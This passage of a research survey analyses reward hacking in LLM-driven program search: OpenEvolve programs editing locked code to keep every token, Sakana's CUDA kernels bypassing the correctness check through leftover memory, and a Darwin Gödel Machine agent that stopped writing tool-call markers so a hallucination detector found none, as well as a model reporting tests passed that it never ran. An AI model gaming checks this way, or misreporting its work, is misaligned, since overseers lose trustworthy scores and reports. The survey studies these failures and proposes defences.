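OpenEvolve didn't enforce the comments that marked the editable region, although Poudel and colleagues had assumed it did. The code that applied the edits accepted changes anywhere in the file, and the default prompt didn't explain the markers. Earlier in the same run, another edit had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5. Nothing suggests that the language model was trying to get around a restriction, since nobody had told it of one.

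Poudel and colleagues discarded the result from iteration 1264 and reported the program from iteration 1073 instead. They call this result only suggestive, because two companion runs stalled before saving anything. They propose making OpenEvolve reject any edit to text outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code. They also propose explaining the markers in the prompt and having the evaluator check for programs that return every position.

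The account of the existing defences is inconsistent. One appendix lists the token-count check among the rules in force during this run, but the program from iteration 1264 could not have received a score if that check had been working. Either the check was absent or something bypassed it. The difference matters to anyone copying the fix, because a check gives little protection if the search can rewrite the code that contains it.

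### Loopholes that mathematicians found

AlphaEvolve's users report similar problems, usually in less detail. A simple example reproduces the loophole that Georgiev and colleagues found in checks at discrete points. Suppose a function must stay positive between 0 and 1 and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20π*x*) − 0.5 equals 0.5 at each of those points and −1.5 halfway between them. A finer set of points only makes this harder to exploit, but a limit on the slope rules it out. If the slope never exceeds *L* in size and the points are *h* apart, a function that is at least *Lh*/2 at every point can't fall below zero between them.

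Georgiev and colleagues also found that the search sometimes drifted towards stable but trivial solutions, which met the stated conditions but were of no interest. The evaluator then needed a better-designed reward. Stricter checks of the existing rules would not have helped, because these solutions broke none of them.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months, in a project that produced more than 2,300 experiments. Before the study, experienced users at Google DeepMind had seen programs raise their scores by returning an unexpected data type that confused the evaluator, and had seen scores rise gradually through luck alone. Bäuerle and colleagues built the mathematicians an interface with a trial run, which lets them look at scores and pictures of the constructions before starting a full search.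 A second AI agent checks the set-up, including the evaluator, for known patterns of reward hacking. It does this before the search begins, so it can't see what the evolved programs later do.

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026), an early user of AlphaEvolve, describes finding loopholes by trial and error. He ran about ten experiments on each of three problems, lasting from a few hours to two days. He found several short runs more useful than one long one because he could repair the tests and the scoring between them.

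Bérczi also designed the score for one problem to guard against a shortcut. The task was to reconstruct a graph from partial copies of it. The numbering of the graph's points should not affect the answer, but a program could do well by relying on the numbering in the test data. He therefore renumbered each test case at random several times and generally counted the worst result, or something close to it. A program that scored 1.0 with one numbering and 0.2 with another would get 0.2 rather than the average, 0.6. This removes the reward for that particular shortcut, and it works because he knew in advance which changes should not affect the answer.

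### Google's precautions

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, lists three risks. The first is that the search raises one part of a combined score and neglects the others. Google Cloud suggests giving that part less weight, perhaps after two or three trial runs. The second is that breaking a rule raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. The page recommends raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid. The third is that a program finds inputs that make the evaluator return too high a score, through rounding errors or leaked test data. For this, Google Cloud recommends using a deterministic evaluator with fixed random seeds and testing the winning programs on held-out data.

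The page adds five general techniques:

- reject programs that use certain Python functions, such as those that run arbitrary code or give access to the operating system;
- confirm that the code outside the editable region hasn't changed;
- run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs;
- treat a program that finishes in microseconds as suspicious, because it has probably memorised the answer;
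- keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see.

The second technique on this list would have caught one of the three KV cache exploits, the program from iteration 1264, because its change was in locked code. It would have missed the first two, which were in code that the language model was free to edit. The other four techniques would probably have missed all three. A program that keeps every token uses no forbidden functions, gives the same output each time, takes a normal amount of time, needs no knowledge of the scoring code and passes on held-out data. Only a check that the program keeps exactly *k* tokens, as it was supposed to, addresses the problem directly, and a general list can't supply that check.

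Fixed random seeds make a result repeatable, but they can hide a fault. For the gross code, BP-OSD gave the same distance in all 30 batches of trials. For a code with *n* = 288, *k* = 32 and a true distance of 4, one version of the method gave estimates between 30 and 44. That spread suggested that the estimates were unreliable, but someone who ran the evaluator with a single fixed seed would have seen only one estimate. Repeating the evaluation with several seeds would have revealed the spread.

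Google Cloud's page doesn't mention the archive or diversity, either as a protection against exploits or as a source of them.

### What the archives did about the exploits

No one reported that an archive had detected or contained an exploit in any of these cases. Poudel and colleagues noticed an implausible score, Cruz-Benito and colleagues had an exact solver, and the mathematicians inspected their results. An archive compares programs by the scores it receives, so it cannot distinguish an exploit from an excellent program.

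The archive could still have limited the damage by keeping compliant programs in other cells, but OpenEvolve's text-based axes were badly suited to this. The missing slice is only five characters long, so a compliant program and a copy without the slice have almost the same length and embedding. They would probably fall into the same cell, where the copy would score higher and replace the compliant program. If one axis had been the share of tokens that a program keeps, the exploits would have had a separate cell, where they would have been easy to see and could not have displaced compliant programs. But a designer who thought of measuring that share would more likely have set a hard limit on it.

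The islands offered a second form of protection, but the evidence on how well it worked is unclear. Poudel and colleagues write that the search discarded the good program from iteration 1073, and that the exploit came from a different line of descent on an unrelated island. With a separate grid on each island, an exploit on one can't directly evict a program on another. The good program may have lost its cell to an elite that arrived from a neighbouring island or to another compliant program, or it may only have lost its position as the best program overall. Poudel and colleagues don't say which. They also don't report which cells the three exploits held, how many descendants they had, or how many islands still contained compliant programs when the runs ended, so readers can't tell how far the exploits had spread between cells.

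Some of this might have been clear from the saved archives. To study which signals the search came to favour, Poudel and colleagues extracted 953 distinct programs from them, but compared only the editable part of each program. The exploit from iteration 1264 was in the locked part.

In what Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's search mode, their standard method for finding constructions, the evolved programs are search procedures, and each one gets a fixed time to improve on the best construction found so far. If the evaluator wrongly accepts an invalid construction with a high score, later programs may start from it regardless of their cell or island, because the construction passes between them outside the archive. They don't report whether this happened. They describe the kinds of loophole they encountered but don't count them, and they don't say how often an exploit became an elite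 or what the archive still held when someone closed the loophole.

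## The AI CUDA Engineer and its archive of GPU kernels

An exploit in an OpenEvolve archive affects only the run that produced it, unless someone reuses the archive. Sakana AI's system, the AI CUDA Engineer, reused programs across tasks by storing the fast GPU code it wrote and showing it to language models as examples for similar tasks. In February 2025 the company announced speed-ups of up to 100 times, but it later admitted that some of the programs had bypassed the correctness check.

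### From PyTorch to CUDA

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and performs an operation such as multiplying two matrices, doing thousands of calculations at once. Neural networks spend most of their computing time in kernels. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Most researchers write their networks in PyTorch, a Python library that calls ready-made kernels. A custom kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, can be faster, for example because it combines two operations and reads the data from memory only once, but few people can write good ones.

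Sakana AI used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 pieces of PyTorch code, from single operations to whole networks. A kernel has to produce the same output as the PyTorch code, and its speed-up is the PyTorch code's running time divided by its own. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages.

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes the network's weights as inputs.
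2. A language model translates the function into CUDA. The evaluator compiles the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If either step fails, a model summarises the error and the system tries again, up to ten times.
3. The search then optimises the kernel for speed. In each of ten generations, a mix of language models proposes four new kernels. The prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest.
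4. Working kernels enter what Sakana AI calls an innovation archive. For a new task, the system finds archived tasks with similar PyTorch code, as measured by embeddings, and adds their kernels to the prompt.

The archive's closest feature to MAP-Elites is a crossover step, which sorts kernels into three clusters by text similarity and prompts a model to combine the fastest from each. The archive has no grid, and it doesn't reserve a place for slow but unusual kernels. Crossover every second generation raised the speed-up on one matrix multiplication from 0.49 to more than 4. Crossover every fourth generation reached only 0.65 on the same task, and the differences on five other tasks were small, so the large gain may have been due to chance.

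The evidence for the archive is also thin, but one result is relevant to the idea of stepping stones. Lange and colleagues optimised kernels for six tasks with and without examples from similar tasks. Compared with using no examples, examples that the system had translated but not yet optimised improved the result on four tasks, made no difference on one and worsened it on one. Examples that it had already optimised worsened the result on five of the six. The fastest kernels were therefore poor stepping stones, perhaps because their optimisations are too specific to one task.

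### The claim and the correction

Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the original claim of kernels "as high as 10—100x faster" than PyTorch's own. By 24 February, four days after the date on Sakana AI's report, a Twitter user, @main_horse, had tested the kernels, and the newsletter was also describing how some of them exploited the evaluation. Sakana AI then amended the report to say that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

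The amended report doesn't explain the exploit further. Six days before Sakana AI's report, METR, which evaluates AI models, had published an account of a similar problem in its own work on KernelBench. One of its kernels was far too fast. PyTorch doesn't erase the previous contents of memory when it allocates an empty block. If the evaluator has just run the reference code, the block may still contain the correct answer, and a kernel that computes nothing can return it. METR believed that this had happened and removed the result. The same fault would fit Sakana AI's description, but nobody has published enough detail to confirm it. Running the new kernel before the reference code, or overwriting the memory in between, would prevent a kernel from returning a leftover answer.

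It is also unclear how common the exploit was. It worked in "a small percentage of cases" according to the amended report, but Import AI quotes the wording "in a number of cases". Even a small percentage can matter a lot because the search keeps the fastest kernel, and a kernel that skips the computation will usually beat all those that perform it. If 1% of proposals contained the exploit, independently of one another, the chance of at least one among a task's 40 proposals would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

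The company apologised to readers. In its correction, which heads the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it said it had strengthened the evaluator to eliminate "many of such loopholes" and would revise its results. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, gives Ha's preliminary estimate of the real improvement as closer to 10% to 100%, or a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times.

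The amended report gives a median speed-up of 1.52 times over the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch, and 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. Where Lange and colleagues acknowledge the exploit, they don't say whether they recalculated these figures with the stronger evaluator. The median is a safer summary than the headline claim because a few falsely high values would change it little. The report still lists speed-ups of 50 times or more for some operations.

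### Reusing kernels that passed a flawed check

When the system keeps only the best kernel for each task, a flaw in the check spoils the results for tasks where a kernel exploits it. Reuse can extend the damage in three ways.

Within a task, an exploit would probably come last in the list of examples because it would be the fastest kernel so far. Lange and colleagues ordered the examples from slowest to fastest so that the language model could infer how to make kernels faster, and from this list it would infer that it should skip the work. Across tasks, retrieval could put the same kernel into the prompt for a similar operation. The same evaluator would judge the new kernel, so a copied exploit could pass again, and the archive would then contain two apparently independent successes.

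The third way an exploit can spread is outside the system, through the published archive. Sakana AI released about 30,600 kernels with their speed-ups and described the roughly 17,500 that had passed the check as verified. On the archive's web page, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange (2025) suggests using the data to train other models, by imitation or by reinforcement learning. If the data contains an exploit, this training could build it into those models' weights.

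According to the sources, some exploits passed the check, and the system was built to show passing kernels to later searches. It is unclear from them whether the system ever showed a language model one of these exploits, or whether any exploit descended from another. @main_horse found the problem by testing Sakana AI's kernels, so some of the published kernels presumably contained it. No source gives a count or reports that another developer trained a model on them.

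The published tests of retrieval show no obvious sign that exploits spread through the archived examples. In one test, the system used archived examples to retry 15 tasks that it had failed to translate, and succeeded on six. Three of the new kernels ran at PyTorch's speed and three at 1% to 3% of it, whereas a kernel that returned a leftover answer should have been very fast. In the six optimisation tests, no search with retrieved examples exceeded a speed-up of 2.6. However, these are few cases, and an exploit that skipped only part of the work could have produced an ordinary speed. To settle the question, someone would have to rerun the archive through a sound evaluator and trace which kernels had appeared in which prompts.

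### Tasks that reward doing nothing

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later examined KernelBench itself in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, and found that many large speed-ups did not require a memory trick. They show two kernels as examples of cheating.

One kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by a second matrix. The PyTorch code performs the full multiplication, zeros included. The kernel multiplies each row of the second matrix by a single number, and is 51 times faster. This method is legitimate, and the speed-up is large mainly because the PyTorch code is wasteful. But the kernel also has a bug that the benchmark misses because it tests only one input size. The kernel handles columns in blocks of 128 and writes zeros for any columns past the edge of the matrix. If the width isn't a multiple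 of 128, those zeros can overwrite the start of the next row.

The other task runs a convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a constant, and applies softmax, followed by tanh and a scaling factor. Softmax rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Averaging leaves only one number at each position, so softmax always returns 1, and the final answer is tanh(1), about 0.76, times the scaling factor, whatever the input. The kernel writes this value everywhere and is 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its output is correct, so a stricter comparison of outputs would not catch it, and the benchmark's designer has to change the task.

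METR had already removed 45 of the 250 tasks for related reasons, including some whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. KernelBench accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed those tasks. Lange, Prasad and colleagues knew of METR's filter but kept the original tasks so they could compare their results with KernelBench's. They also said they had checked their best kernels for trivial code.

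The follow-up paper applies similar filters to KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and adds one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for wasteful PyTorch code. Together, the filters exclude nearly 90 tasks, most of them on Claude's judgement alone. The first report had singled out eight kernels for these simpler tasks, and the filters exclude the tasks for six of them.

| Measurement | Speed-up over PyTorch |
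|---|---|
| Announcement, February 2025 | up to 10 to 100 |
| David Ha's preliminary estimate after the exploit | about 1.1 to 2 |
| Amended report, median of all 250 tasks | 1.34 |
| Follow-up system, average of 200 tasks | 3.13 |
| Follow-up system, average without the excluded tasks | 1.49 |

The last two rows come from a newer version of the system, so they don't show what the original kernels would have scored under a sound evaluator. The difference between the two rows isn't all due to cheating either, because some of it comes from kernels, like the one for diagonal matrices, that really do run faster than the code they replace. Still, 1.49 is close to what others have found. METR's agent averaged 1.81 with its best single model, on METR's own filtered set of tasks. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a later system that solved all 250 tasks correctly and averaged 1.56 on the 100 simplest,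 over a default PyTorch baseline.

Stronger models have since raised the standard for generated kernels. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports one first, one second and one third place in a contest with 245 submissions. Coding agents wrote every line of the team's kernels.

### What the new evaluator changed

The follow-up paper introduces a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes, random seeds and ways of setting the network's weights, allows errors of at most 0.00001, and times kernels in more than one way. The tasks come from practical networks, including an image classifier and the Llama language model, and some cover the backward pass used in training. These changes make it harder for a kernel to pass by returning a memorised or constant answer.

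On the twelve tasks, the best kernels ranged from slightly slower than ordinary PyTorch to 12.5 times faster. The highest figure was for layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network. PyTorch can also compile its code to make it faster, and the same kernel was more than five times slower than the compiled version (a speed-up of 0.18). On another task, a kernel was slightly slower than ordinary PyTorch but 25 times faster than the compiled version. Even when a kernel doesn't cheat the benchmark, its measured speed-up can therefore depend heavily on the baseline.

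The search still optimised speed for one input size. When Lange and colleagues tried other sizes, the kernels for layer normalisation and a simple network layer lost some of their advantage, while a kernel for a block of an image network kept it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies this performance gap on a larger scale by evaluating agent-optimised code, including GPU kernels, on held-out tasks.

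The new system also adds three language models as verifiers. It generates eight kernels at a time, and the verifiers predict whether each will compile, use memory correctly and give the right numbers. The four with the most votes go on to the GPU for testing. On balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, the verifiers' accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%. Using them raised the share of valid kernels for the forward pass, which computes a network's output, from 55–70% to 80–85%.

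Those figures measure how well the verifiers detect ordinary mistakes, not exploits. All three verifiers would be correct to pass the kernel that writes a constant, since it compiles, uses memory properly and gives the right numbers. A kernel that the verifiers wrongly passed would still have to pass the hardware tests, but those tests are reliable only if the tasks are well designed.

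## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive that keeps weak agents

The AI CUDA Engineer searched for faster kernels, but the system that wrote the kernels stayed the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, describes a search over the systems that write code. Every program in this search is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the code that lets it run commands and edit files. Each agent produces new agents by rewriting its own code.

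The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after a machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Goedel Machines*, which rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so the DGM tests each changed agent on a coding benchmark instead. It also keeps agents that do worse than their parents, in case they lead to better ones later.

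### How an agent joins the archive

The search starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or replacing their entire contents. The language model inside the agent never changes, so the search can improve only the surrounding code.

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement.
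3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive with its score. Otherwise discard it.

The condition in step 5 resembles the pass-or-fail test in minimal-criteria novelty search. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported problems in Python projects, 51.3% of the new agents met the condition. Agents that enter the archive stay there permanently. The archive isn't divided into cells, so a new agent never has to outperform an existing one to enter.

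The archive protects weak agents from deletion, and the parent-selection rule gives them a chance to be used. An agent's weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. The example below applies the rule to a hypothetical archive of three agents.

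| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 10% |

A solves far more tasks than B, but B is the most likely to be chosen as a parent because the search has already built on A four times. B's weight halves once it has a working child.

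The second factor measures how little the search has explored from an agent, not how much the agent differs from the others, though the paper's appendix calls it a "novelty bonus". An exact copy of A would enter the archive with A's score and no children, so its weight would be 0.5, five times A's. A parent whose children all fail to edit code also keeps its full bonus, since only working children count.

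Zhang and colleagues write that the search keeps an agent if it is "interestingly new", a phrase they connect to work in which a language model judges interest. But no step of the algorithm tests whether an agent is interestingly new, and they mention keeping only the most interesting agents as a possible extension. The DGM is therefore evidence about keeping and revisiting weak programs, but not about interestingness judges or distance-based novelty. ShinkaEvolve weights parents in a way related to the DGM's.

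### Eighty iterations

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, making one new agent per iteration. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked were solvable, the best agent solved 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The best human-designed open-source agent solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has programming exercises in six languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and on o3-mini for Polyglot.

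The winning agents had better tools and procedures. One change let an agent replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and many later improvements built on the agent that introduced this change. Other changes made an agent attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt.

Three altered versions of the system help show what the archive contributed. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

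| Version | Parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | any agent, by the weights above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | any agent, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | the latest agent that can edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. But it replaced its current agent with each new working one, even when the new one was worse, so it could lose its best agent, as the evolution strategies did in Feiden and Garcke's mazes. The greedy version can't lose its best agent, so it is a better test of whether weak parents help. It scored about 17 points higher than the version without an archive on SWE-bench and 16 points higher on Polyglot. The full system scored about 10 and 8 points higher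 than the greedy version, which is the estimated benefit of sometimes choosing parents other than the top scorer.

These estimates are rough. The SWE-bench result appears to come from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they don't report these figures for the other versions. An 8-point difference on 50 tasks is only four tasks.

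In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but descendants of each later outscored all their predecessors. A search that accepted only improvements would have dropped both. Some of each drop may be noise, because an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. Keeping lower-scoring agents is useful either way, because it preserves both real stepping stones and good agents that an unlucky test has underrated.

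### Choosing parents by their descendants

If weak agents can have strong descendants, an agent's own score may be a poor guide to which one to modify next. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) checked this in finished searches. For each agent, it compared the value the search had used to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants. For the DGM's scores, the correlation was 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot.

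The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) rates an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent P passes 4 of 10 tests and has two children that pass 7 of 10 each, while agent Q passes 5 of 10 and has one child that passes 2 of 10. P's pooled rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and Q's is 7 out of 20, or 35%, so HGM favours P. The DGM's formula would give Q almost three times P's weight, because Q has the higher score and fewer children.

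HGM draws a random value for each agent from a distribution that narrows as results accumulate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results can therefore be picked even when another has a higher pooled rate. HGM also chooses between making a new agent and running another test on an existing one, whereas the DGM tests every new agent on a batch of tasks straight away.

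The pooled rates correlated better with later success, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing each agent's best descendant so that the outcome wouldn't be used to predict itself. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, HGM's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41, but its lead on Polyglot grows.

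Better prediction improved the final agents only slightly. After 800 task evaluations on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM's chosen agent solved 56.7% and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, HGM's agent solved 30.5% and the DGM's 27.1%. HGM used much less computing time, with 517 allocated processor-hours against the DGM's 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of that saving comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from the new parent rule.

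Newer language models have also made the DGM's absolute scores less impressive. In a larger experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification, and HGM raised this to 61.4%.

If a descendant found an exploit, pooling would count its false passes towards the rating of every ancestor, so the search would be more likely to return to that branch. The DGM's rule would reward the agent with the exploit but not its ancestors.

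### Evidence against overfitting

In the DGM's SWE-bench runs, the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. The agent couldn't see them while solving the task, but a proposal could in principle have put the answer in the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to propose changes that would help on any project. They also read the logs and modifications and found no sign of hard-coded solutions.

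They also tested the best agents under conditions that the search had not used, with a different language model or on the other benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
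| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot and did almost as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Memorised answers to SWE-bench tasks can't explain that gain. The evidence that the Polyglot agent's changes transfer is weaker. They added 4.5 points on SWE-bench and just over one point on Polyglot with either Claude model, so they may have helped mainly with o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models.

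The Polyglot results also suggest some overfitting. The starting agent solved about 14% of both the 50 tasks used in the search and the full benchmark. The best evolved agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks but 30.7% of the full benchmark, so about two-thirds of its gain carried over to the full benchmark. Part of the shortfall is to be expected from picking the best of many agents on a small, noisy test.

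### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of gaming when they gave the DGM a different goal. When its prompt contained a very long history of tool calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote an imaginary call and its result as ordinary text. In one example, it reported that all six tests had passed, although it had not run any. The DGM's new goal was to find an agent that would prevent this.

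To detect invented calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated its own history would copy the markers, so the evaluator searched the model's text for them. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for having no invented calls. An agent with none could earn up to 1 more if every call to Claude used a tool. Its score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.

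The search ran for 150 iterations. The second-best agent, node 96, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a call from the text if the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a partial solution without gaming. Deleting invented calls stops the agent from relying on false results later. But it may also remove them from the text that the evaluator reads, so the score doesn't show how often the model still invented calls.

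Node 114 got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite instructions not to change the markers, its code stopped writing them and recorded each tool call in a different format. The model now had no markers to copy, so the evaluator found none, but the problem of invented calls remained.

The edit may not have been a deliberate attempt to defeat the check. The model's comment on the change describes a switch to a structured format, which programmers often make for ordinary reasons. The search rewarded the edit regardless of the reason, as with the lost slice in the KV cache programs.

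The coding agents could not see the checking functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they don't give counts. This supports Google Cloud's advice to keep the scoring code out of the model's sight, but hiding the functions was not enough, because they relied on markers written by code that the agent was free to change. If the researchers had recorded the tool calls outside the agent's code, no edit to the agent could have removed the evidence.

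One advantage of the DGM keeping everything was that node 96 stayed in the archive after node 114 outscored it. In a MAP-Elites grid, node 114 would have replaced node 96 if both had fallen in the same cell. But node 114 still ranked first in the archive, and a person had to recognise that the lower-scoring agent was better.

### The lineage as an audit record

The archive stores each agent's parent, code changes and test results. Once Zhang and colleagues suspected node 114, they had only two modifications to check, and they could see that the one that produced it had removed the markers.

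With such a record, researchers can find where an exploit entered, identify every agent that inherited it, and go back to an earlier version. The record covers all of the agent's code, unlike Poudel and colleagues' comparison of their archived programs. But it doesn't flag exploits, so somebody has to suspect an agent first.

A longer ancestry is also harder to review. The changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent fill many pages. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complicated for people to understand, which would make even a complete record less useful.

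### Letting the agent edit the search

An agent in the DGM can change its own tools and procedures, but not the step that proposes improvements, the parent-selection rule or the evaluator. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposing step editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The system keeps the archive and a parent-selection rule like the DGM's, and in the main experiments the hyperagents could not change that rule or the evaluator.

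The reason for the change is that the DGM's proposing step contains instructions written for coding. Being good at coding also helps an agent modify itself, but being good at reviewing papers, for instance, may not. Without coding-specific instructions, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM on Polyglot, and their median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, with a median accuracy of 71% on held-out papers, while the original DGM's median stayed at zero. A version of the DGM that the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' result.

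This project also compared its full system with a version that had no archive. Without the archive, median accuracy on paper review stayed at zero, compared with 71% for the full system. The starting agent had scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gap reflects a failure to learn the format. As in the DGM experiment, the version without an archive could lose its best agent, so the result can't show how much the search gained from using weak agents as parents.

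Some hyperagents wrote code to track their scores over time and to keep notes for later generations. One set of notes recorded that generation 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers, and included a proposal to combine its approach with that of generation 64. The meta agent can read the whole archive, including the results of agents that are not its ancestors, so an idea or an exploit could pass between branches without appearing in the line of descent. Tracing it would require the logs of prompts and tool calls, which Zhang and colleagues publish with their code.

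Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, use a similar arrangement to design optimisation algorithms. Their search chooses parents by score and number of children, and the agent that directs the changes can edit its own instructions and read the full history.

In an appendix, *Hyperagents* reports preliminary experiments in which the system also modifies the parent-selection rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest making the evaluation process editable in future work, but they say that keeping it fixed makes the experiments more stable and safer. They kept the final test tasks hidden from the agents, but acknowledge that this doesn't prevent an agent from gaming the training score. An agent that could edit the evaluator could raise its score by changing the scoring code directly, which would be simpler than what node 114 did.

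## ShinkaEvolve, which rejects programs with similar text

The Darwin Gödel Machine admits any agent that still works, even a copy of one it already has. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program search from Sakana AI, instead rejects near-copies before running them, by comparing each new program's text with the programs it has kept. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, present the system as a way to get good results from few evaluations. Their main test was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and ShinkaEvolve found a better arrangement than AlphaEvolve's within 150 evaluations.

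### The filter

The comparison uses embeddings, as OpenEvolve's diversity axis did. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, agree in direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths when the lists are treated as arrows. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. Two lists that point the same way have a similarity of 1.

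1. A language model proposes a change to the parent program. If the proposal alters code outside the editable region, ShinkaEvolve discards it and asks for another.
2. An embedding model converts the editable part of the new program into a list of numbers.
3. ShinkaEvolve computes its similarity to the programs on the same island and takes the highest value.
4. If that value is 0.95 or less, the program goes on to the evaluator.
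5. If it is higher, a second language model compares the new program with the existing one and decides whether they are meaningfully different. ShinkaEvolve rejects the new program if they are not.

Step 1 enforces a boundary that OpenEvolve left open in the KV cache runs.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reprints the instructions for the model in step 5. The model should treat differences in algorithm, structure or function as meaningful, along with parameter settings that could affect performance, and ignore renamed variables, formatting, comments and minor tidying. Its job is narrower than an interestingness judge's. It receives the two pieces of code but not their scores or a description of the task, so it can judge whether a change is more than cosmetic but not whether the change is worthwhile.

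The judge can only admit programs that would otherwise be rejected for having a similarity above 0.95. Programs at or below that threshold skip the judge, so an old algorithm written in sufficiently different text reaches the evaluator without review.

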